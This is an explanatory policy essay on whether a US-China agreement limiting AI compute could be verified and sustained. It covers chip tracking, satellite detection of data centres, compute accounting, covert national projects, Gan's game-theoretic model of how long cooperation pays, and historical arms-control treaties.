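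It also makes seeking an agreement politically riskier. When Sanders discussed international cooperation at an event with two Chinese scientists this spring, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese AI officials. Chinese advocates of restraint have a similar problem. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said the plan's first line, about a race for dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

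That participant was complaining about American policy, which does more damage than commentary. Beijing's suspicion also comes from American policy. Before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety negotiations might become another attempt to contain the country's technology, a fear that years of export controls have encouraged. Chinese officials could still point to those controls even if critics stopped calling a deal unrealistic.

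Trump and Xi agreed to open the dialogue in May, even though most commentary in both countries assumed a race. The incident channel came in September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in and following weeks of public alarm about AI. The timing suggests that a frightening event can lead the two governments to accept a small measure they had not agreed on before, but neither has yet offered to limit its own chips.

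## Whether cheating could be detected

If Washington and Beijing ever offered to limit their chips, each would want proof that the other was complying. Dodge and Hochberg say that nobody can inspect computing time, trained models or engineers. People who study how to verify compliance are more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It still concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

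Much of the equipment for detecting cheating doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart surveyed the methods and judged that the vast majority still need years of research and development. They remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for technology. An inspector who can walk into a data centre, count the chips and put up cameras doesn't need a sophisticated device. AI therefore does leave something to inspect, contrary to what the critics claim, but the checks governments could carry out soon depend on letting foreign inspectors into their buildings.

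*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides detection into three tasks for governments: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory to a monitored data centre, and checking what the monitored chips are doing. Failure at any of them would leave room for a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals focus on chips that are already monitored, although hidden chips are the harder problem.

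### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would first declare its chips, and inspectors would visit the declared sites to count them. Undeclared chips would be harder to detect. Investigators can look for evidence of them in sales records, company documents and building permits, or look for the buildings that house them.

Public records already show who owns most frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to small companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. But inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though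 it looked just for the largest sites.

The cooling equipment of a large data centre shows up in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records can narrow the search, but they can't identify data centres on their own because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock.

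The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with their own satellites and informants. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to hide one, inspectors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

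People may reveal a site that satellites miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Someone who exposed a secret military project in China would need that protection, because they would risk far more than an American who reports a fraud.

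### How many chips could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project estimates that officials could find 98.5% of existing chips. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled total in *Diversion and resale* (2026). If inspectors missed 1.5% of China's stock, about 30,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. The United States has roughly eight times as much compute, so missing the same percentage there would leave about 240,000 hidden.

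Running at 40% of full speed, 30,000 H100-equivalents could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight months. They could exceed the limit in the MIRI draft in half a day. So even a search that found 98.5% of the chips could miss enough of them for a serious violation. But the hidden chips would provide little computing power compared with what leading AI companies have. The American company xAI alone had about 20 times as much at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

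It is not entirely clear what the missing 1.5% is a share of. Astral Codex Ten applies it to each country's own chips. Plan A's analysis of covert projects instead estimates that, if China started preparing a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the whole world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. At the end of 2025 that would have been roughly 20,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the hidden stock might be ten times larger than the simple calculation implies. Plan A reports that its creators' intuitions differed on this subject and that they remain very uncertain.

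Smuggling is the best reason to doubt the estimate for China. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled compute is more than 40 times the 30,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors could miss. American sales records can't resolve this uncertainty, because smugglers deliberately hide where the chips go, and ChinaTalk describes the size of China's total stock as an unanswered question. A figure like 98.5% is therefore plausible only if Beijing itself finds and declares most of the smuggled chips, or if they have become a much smaller part of China's stock by the time of a deal.

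#### How long would a secret project need?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The main assumption is that the speed of AI research depends on compute. One of Plan A's creators gives an example in which a secret Chinese project has 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. By then, in the Plan A scenario, the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research, so the secret project would have one two-hundredth as much research compute as everyone else combined.

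Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute triples the speed of research. By that rule, the secret project would need about 12 years to make the progress that the rest of the world together would make in one. But no single company has all the world's research compute. One of the plan's creators has also said that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the same rule, it would need only about five years to match one year of those laboratories' progress.

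The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed than this arithmetic, but the comparison shows how much a decade of safety depends on rough assumptions. The team also relies on somebody exposing a secret project. If the risk of exposure were one in five each year, the project would have a 33% chance of staying hidden for five years and an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten. Plan A estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

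### Tracking new chips

Inspectors could track future chips more easily than existing ones. Few factories make leading AI chips and their memory, so inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient today. If it failed, governments could stop production. Factories for frontier chips are also too large and complicated for anyone to build secretly at present. If tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

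That conclusion leaves out law, commercial interests and sovereignty, which might cause problems before the technology does. Chinese chipmakers would have to admit inspectors, and Taiwan would have to accept an arrangement between two larger powers over TSMC, its most important company.

After installation, cameras could confirm that chips stayed in their data centres. Remote checks would be less intrusive. Servers in known places would send signals to a chip and use the time it took to reply to calculate its maximum distance from them. Scher and Thiergart warn that these checks probably require chips with better protection against tampering.

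The cost of registration and inspections would probably be modest. Astral Codex Ten's defence of chip regulation guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. Some of the paperwork already exists. Rules that the Trump administration issued in January 2026 for certain chip sales to China require chipmakers to identify their customers, certify physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips.

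#### What smuggling shows about enforcement

Many chips already get past current export controls. Epoch AI tallied public allegations that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s were diverted or went missing, though most of these allegations have not been proven in court. It assumes that investigators have noticed between 10% and 80% of all diversion. In the largest indictment, US prosecutors accused people who worked for the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company.

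Counting chips can also reveal a problem. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The reports do not establish where the rest went. A tracking system would be used to find such mismatches, but it would have to do so within days or weeks, before anyone could make much use of the missing chips.

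Epoch AI also notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Under an agreement, China would have to ban such sales, and inspectors could question buyers as well as sellers. Smuggling is therefore strong evidence that the size of China's existing stock is uncertain, but weaker evidence of how many chips would be smuggled once Beijing had promised to help stop it. If Beijing secretly continued to help smugglers, inspections at factories and in transit would still make smuggling harder.

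#### Phones and laptops

Tracking would not cover ordinary consumer devices, which also contain chips that can do some AI work. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. No government could borrow that many devices in secret. The loophole would grow if people bought many more devices. In that case, the plan suggests limiting production or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

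### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once chips are in a monitored building, inspectors still have to tell forbidden training and permitted work apart. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits and cameras | How many chips there are and whether they stay in place | Possible now, given access |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups can answer users but can't efficiently train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
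| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the owner's records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared work | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Measuring power use | Whether the chips are probably training a model | Hard to rely on if a government is trying to deceive inspectors |

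Inspectors could combine these methods in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner keeps a record of every job, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The owner has to show that the unverified part is too small for a forbidden training run.

The lower the ceiling on training runs, the larger the share of a site's computing inspectors must verify. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verified 95% of them, the rest would equal 5,000 chips running for a month. At two-fifths of full speed, those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations, which is a fiftieth of Grok 4's training run but ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. To enforce MIRI's ceiling at this one site, inspectors would have to verify about 99.5% of the chip-hours every month. A higher ceiling would be much easier to verify but would permit more dangerous models.

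Inspectors could check a sample of the work instead of repeating all of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the data passing between chips. The chips' owner would commit to its records in advance, and inspectors would examine a random sample of them on computers with no outside connection. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise that work as forbidden, and the devices would have to capture all the data. But the design does not require chips that both governments trust, and such chips would be very hard to arrange.

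These checks suit rules about training, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to monitor what finished models are used for, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy.

#### Cost and readiness

Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that later equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising his interview with 80,000 Hours). The chips alone for a site with 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion at their launch price, so the later equipment would add at least $3.4 million to $34 million. If he is even roughly right, money is not a serious obstacle to verification.

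The time needed to develop the technology may be an obstacle. Astral Codex Ten says the technology in Plan A could be ready in one to two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations that are building it and may be inclined to optimism. Scher and Thiergart say development would take years but give no single date for the whole system. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends hardware testbeds, prize competitions and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that engineers still have much to demonstrate.

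If leaders wanted an agreement before the verification equipment was ready, they could switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because one operator can cut the power to a whole facility. But a shutdown would be extremely unpopular with the companies and customers who use those chips.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

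Methods for finding hidden chips stop working when a cluster is small enough, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Suppose building a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use. After a little over two years, a project would need only 10,000, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. After four years it would need about 1,200, which inspectors would have to find in an ordinary-looking building.

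Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Tracking and monitoring remain effective longer because inspectors follow each chip individually, no matter how few a project needs. This is a strong reason to start monitoring early, before the number of chips a project needs falls, because inspectors won't have to search later for chips they already monitor.

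Supporters can also reply that algorithms would improve more slowly under an agreement, because today's rate of improvement comes from large companies testing ideas on enormous clusters. Scher cites research finding that the benefits of several of the most consequential innovations depend on the scale of training, so a small hidden team would struggle to discover and confirm such innovations. Plan A would also try to make most progress come from additional compute, which a secret project can't copy.

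Plan A's requirement to publish research would give a secret project each new algorithm as soon as everyone else received it, and Plan A acknowledges that nobody could then take the discovery back. Astral Codex Ten concedes that an agreement that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. It expects this to take decades with some effort to slow the trend, whereas the threefold rate would make detection difficult within a few years. Algorithmic progress doesn't prevent governments from verifying an agreement now, but it could make verification fail well before researchers solve alignment.

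### Research is harder to watch than chips

MIRI would prohibit much of the research that produces better algorithms, so inspectors would have to detect experiments far smaller than a frontier training run. Scher reports that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of a cluster that small would not need to hide it, because anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

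Inspectors would therefore have to watch people and organisations as well as hardware. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, some with long precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and similar auditors could work full-time inside AI companies. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though none has ever done so.

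Other mechanisms would be new or less reliable. AI systems might screen all the code at certain companies for forbidden research, but inspectors would have to check that no code skipped the screening and that nobody had fooled the AI reviewer. Employers might install monitoring software on researchers' computers. Scher also includes lie detectors but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. He acknowledges that some of the 28 mechanisms aren't ready and that others may prove undesirable.

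Scher's best reply to the objection is that small experiments are rarely enough. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster. Prohibition would also discourage most people from trying. He guesses that frontier research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

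The threat of prison would deter a company much more than a government's own secret team, which has nothing to fear from domestic prosecutors. Inspectors can interview a few thousand human experts, but a government could also replace many of them with copies of an AI model, which are much harder to find. A ban on research could therefore slow open progress considerably while giving Washington little assurance about a secret project in China, or Beijing about one in the United States.

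### Inspections expose secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for why arms control fails. Rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each would need to see enough of the other's forces to verify compliance. The same access might reveal where those forces are and how to defeat them. If inspectors can't verify compliance without learning enough to endanger the country they inspect, the two sides keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

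AI fits their theory well. A complete register of data centres would also give the two governments a list of targets if they were considering sabotage. Inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets, as Daley warned. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges. It also includes the difficulty of proving a negative, since inspecting known sites cannot show that there are no others.

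Engineers are looking for ways to prove compliance without revealing secrets. A remote location check might reveal only a chip's general area. AI reviewers could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it broke the rules. Nvidia's chips already support "confidential computing", which could let two governments run a test they had both approved without seeing each other's data. But Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough to protect such a test from a well-resourced government.

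The inspection methods that could be used soonest would also reveal the most secrets. Governments could begin visits and install cameras almost at once, but most methods that would protect secrets need years of work. Leaders who wanted an agreement in a crisis would have to accept more intrusive inspections than if they had prepared in advance. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that a sudden deal is less likely than Plan A's supporters hope, but it also gives governments a reason to develop less intrusive methods now.

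Chinese and Western scholars are already doing some of that preparation together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification, and argue that better verification could let the two countries work together on a wider range of risks. Such research can continue without commitments from either government.

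Plan A would partly solve this problem by making companies publish their research, which would leave inspectors fewer commercial secrets to discover. For military data centres, negotiators would still have to agree to let inspectors in, find a way to limit the chips there without looking inside, or accept that each country might be keeping an unknown number of chips in reserve.

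## Whether an agreement would last

Even if inspectors caught every violation, a compute agreement could collapse because one of the governments no longer wanted it. This is a central objection to Plan A in Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (July 2026), which argues that monitoring can reveal violations but can't give either country a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A government can promise to limit its computing power for ten years, but it or its successor could still change course after five.

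Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of its deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, gives about 50% and credits a colleague's analysis. The same co-author sees a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to act. On these estimates, an ordinary political breakdown is more likely than the cheating most critics warn about.

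These figures are judgements. If the risk were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean about 6% a year and a 27% chance of the agreement lasting two decades. That would be a bigger problem for the MIRI draft, whose restrictions might have to last that long or longer. The post favours Plan A over a complete halt partly for this reason.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal might end if a country ignored everyone's threats, stopped letting others see into its data centres, or went to war over something unrelated, such as Taiwan. Better inspections would not prevent such a war.

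Friedman also doubts that either government is set up to keep such an agreement. An American president can't simply order it, because Congress controls laws and spending, data centre owners can sue, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president could make the agreement without the Senate, but the next president could undo it just as easily. China's government can direct its companies much more easily, but it is poorly suited to independent audits or outside limits on the Party.

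### Settling disputes

The two governments would have many disagreements that didn't involve cheating. For example, American companies might publish a new training method that Chinese officials thought unsafe and American officials didn't. Under Plan A, governments would bargain over it, and the more powerful ones would have more say. A critic on the forum LessWrong considers the plan incomplete because it explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's chips but not how they would decide what to prohibit. Trade agreements often include procedures for settling disputes, so that governments don't have to threaten each other whenever they disagree. The US and China would presumably want such procedures too, since the agreement would put large parts of their economies at each other's mercy.

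The critic doubts that anyone could easily devise a procedure for settling disagreements. Washington and Beijing would each reject one that favoured the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. Without an agreed procedure, any serious disagreement could end the deal. One of Plan A's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design.

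Cold War negotiators partly solved this problem in the ABM Treaty, which set up a joint commission where American and Soviet officials could raise suspected violations in private. The commission had no deciding vote and did not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it gave both sides somewhere to take smaller complaints.

Friedman would go further by having third parties settle disputes. He would also begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and notice periods for leaving. Governments would find such an agreement easier to keep, partly because it would require less of them, but it might do little to slow AI.

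### How a deal changes the incentives to keep it

An agreement can gradually change the conditions that made both countries want it. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the chips that countries would build during the slowdown in the Plan A scenario to dry wood piled up near a fire. Software progress pauses from about 2030, but the world's compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites Plan A's estimate that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

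Kokotajlo's more cautious rule of thumb gives about four days in 2040. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to produce results, can't go faster however many chips a developer has. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could compress a year into a day, but compressing it into a month or two would still leave other governments very little time to react.

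Banned algorithms would accumulate along with chips, because researchers would publish even methods that governments later banned. A country that left the deal could start using all of them immediately.

Plan A would also shrink the American advantage in compute from about ten to one before the deal to less than two to one by 2040, and China would have all the published algorithms. Forethought worries that China would be much better placed to win a race that began after the deal broke down than one that began today. An American president who agreed to the deal would have a reason to leave early, while the lead was still large. Chinese leaders could foresee this, so they would value the American promise less from the start.

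Whether a deal that collapsed would be worse than no deal depends on how dangerous an immediate race would have been. If an immediate race were 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster race later could hardly be worse, but it could be much worse if the original risk were 10% and a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual.

### A model of how long cooperation pays

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how growing compute could end an agreement that both countries had good reason to sign. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. His model has a leader and a follower that have both stopped developing stronger AI but continue with safety research. At each review date, either country can secretly start advancing again. The four possible outcomes for a country are worth these amounts to it:

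| Outcome | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't answer | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these payoffs by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

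The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier two-country example at low risk, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

#### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Monitoring can deter cheating. If the rival discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own development and both countries get a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would otherwise get only 0.6. If a cheating country has a probability q of being caught in time, its expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2q. Once q reaches about 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 it would get by complying.

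Inspectors would need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a violation to remove the incentive to cheat. But a government that cheated anyway, through recklessness or miscalculation, would succeed about two times in three.

A shorter response window requires more monitoring. If inspectors would discover a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32% when m × w = 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be 0.032, or an average of one finding every 31 months. With a 6-month window, the rate of findings has to double.

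Cooperation also has to remain worthwhile after monitoring is taken into account. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is otherwise worth only 1.5 more than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. With these numbers, the shortest response window at which monitoring can deter cheating and still be worthwhile is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

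#### Why the window shrinks

In the example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to learn, so the final part of its progress depends on its own research.

Secret research gets faster during the pause, even though nobody is openly developing stronger AI. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up.

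| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0. The follower's visible lag stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap between the two countries' models would not notice that the window had shrunk.

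#### What moves the date

Changing one assumption at a time moves the last date at which cooperation is worthwhile:

| Change to the example | Last date (month) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
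| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The model's range ends at month 31.8, but this does not mean that cooperation fails then. The pause Gan models lasts 36 months, so a side that cheated that late would not have time to catch up before development restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs double, the critical window becomes 13.8 months, which is longer than the window at the start.

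Matched safety research helps cooperation last because it makes cooperating more attractive but not cheating. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%. Restraint is then worth about 2.6, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but cooperation would still last longer than without the research as long as that cost rose by no more than 27%. The technical exchanges that Sheehan favours would therefore also be useful as part of an agreement that limits development.

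If a follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind and relied on its own research, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. With monitoring at its baseline cost, no agreement could start. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would remain worthwhile for only about five months. If China caught up in chips, negotiators might find it easier to agree on equal limits, but each country would have less time to respond if the other broke them.

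#### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. Even when cooperation is worthwhile, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither country gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race. Leaders would still have to persuade each other that they meant to comply.

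The results also depend on how dangerous a race is, and more danger doesn't always make cooperation easier to sustain. When Gan uses the much higher risks in his simulation of AI progress, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, but cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With milder risks, at which a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and cooperation ends almost at once.

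A more basic assumption is that a country loses its position as soon as a secret programme passes its paused AI. In the example, a follower that cheated from the beginning would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If being first to that milestone is what matters, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage, and its shrinking catch-up time would matter much less. Catch-up time matters most if a government could use a temporary lead to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's weapons.

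Gan also leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspections might expose, both of which would make cooperation harder. But he also leaves out the possibility of renewing the agreement repeatedly, which might make cooperation easier by giving each country more reason to protect its reputation.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's long pause runs from 2035 to 2040, so Gan's baseline date would come less than a third of the way through. Planning a longer pause doesn't change the date. When he assumes slower AI progress, it is month 19.1 whether the pause is planned to last three years or six.

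Slower growth in compute would make a large difference. According to Forethought, Plan A projects that compute will grow by between 25% and 100% a year from 2034, whereas in Gan's example it quadruples each year. If it grew by about 60% a year, his equations would put the last date at roughly month 50 of the 60, assuming the response window still began at 12 months.

But Gan's pause starts when AI can automate programming, whereas Plan A's long pause starts later, when AI already matches the best human experts. In his model, AI at that level makes research ten times as fast for the same compute, so a secret programme might catch up much sooner. Plan A would also have spent several years helping China catch up, which moves the two countries closer to the case where cooperation is hardest to sustain. The best hope for a five-year pause is therefore to keep compute growing slowly and make monitoring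 cheap before the pause begins.

If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden project would have only the chips it started with, and its research would not speed up as it does in the model. The greater danger would then be that a government expelled the inspectors and used its declared data centres for forbidden training. Everyone would know about the violation at once, but the government would have years of additional compute.

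### Would destroying the new chips help?

Plan A deals with this danger by letting each country destroy the compute that the other has built since the deal. In principle, this would solve Gan's problem, because a country that left in the fourth year would be back to roughly the number of chips it had when it signed, and its rival would have about as long to respond as at the beginning. The threat of destruction would not affect a hidden project, but good tracking would keep such a project from growing.

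Forethought doubts that the destruction would happen quickly enough. With so much compute available, a delay of a few days could be fatal. A government planning to break the deal might secretly disable the switches in its chips, send its trained models elsewhere, and land troops to defend its data centres. Keeping that government's military away from the data centres would help. But if Europe also reached the frontier of AI, some of its data centres would probably be within reach of China and others within reach of the United States. The United States would then depend on China to destroy some of the chips that threatened it.

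A government might also decide not to carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because the cheating country could quickly rebuild them unless its rival also destroyed the chip factories and the robots that could build more. By then, those factories and robots might be most of the cheating country's economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and companies would fight such an agreement far harder.

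The threat would also restrain China more than the United States. Under Plan A, each country keeps a reserve of chips that would survive a breakdown, in proportion to what it had before the deal. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but their shares of the reserves would be 80% and 8%. If China punished an American violation, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. China might reasonably prefer to race with the chips it had, while an American president might see a breakdown as a way to recover the old lead.

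Friedman adds that valuable, undefended data centres could tempt a nervous government to seize or destroy them first. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues for leaving them exposed because, if they stood further from the rival's territory, the two countries might fight over them or one might successfully defend its own. Exposure makes destruction more certain whether the deal has collapsed or a government only thinks it has.

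Forethought suggests that, to prevent hesitation, AI systems might eventually bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could ruin both economies. Automatic strikes would also be hard to reconcile with the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

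Davidson's best argument for instead freezing data centre construction and relying on better software is that a freeze is easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be dangerous, governments could allow more chips later, but if they had already allowed the chips, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy them.

One drawback of a freeze is that hidden projects can copy software much more easily than chips. Another is that developers with limited compute might turn to models that reason in a form people can't read, which would make the models harder to supervise. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall. But an agreement based on a freeze looks more likely to last, because it doesn't rely on a president or general secretary to wreck his own economy to punish a rival.

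### How long past agreements lasted

Supporters of Plan A accept that agreements weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten describes the deal's collapse as the biggest danger of moving too slowly, and argues that the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The plan needs about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040.

| Agreement | In effect | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| START | 1994–2009 | It expired on schedule, and New START replaced it after a gap of 14 months |
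| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired three years later |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018, with the United States | President Trump withdrew |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | It remains in force |

Together, the two START treaties limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for about thirty years, under US presidents of both parties. They fit Aschenbrenner's point that a country gains little by cheating when both sides keep large arsenals, though it might gain more from a secret advance in AI.

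Russia suspended its participation in New START, including inspections, over American support for Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits on warheads. A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt a compute agreement in the same way. Such an agreement would also rely more heavily on inspectors than New START did, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing.

The Iran deal is the clearest case of an agreement that failed without a detected breach of its main limits. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. The deal was easier to leave because President Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, but Senate approval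 did not keep the United States in the ABM or INF treaties.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has lasted longest. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply. Members of the protocol restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, and rich members help poorer ones pay for substitutes. The protocol has also survived cheating. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China produced CFC-11, a banned gas. Scientists detected the emissions in the atmosphere, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted.

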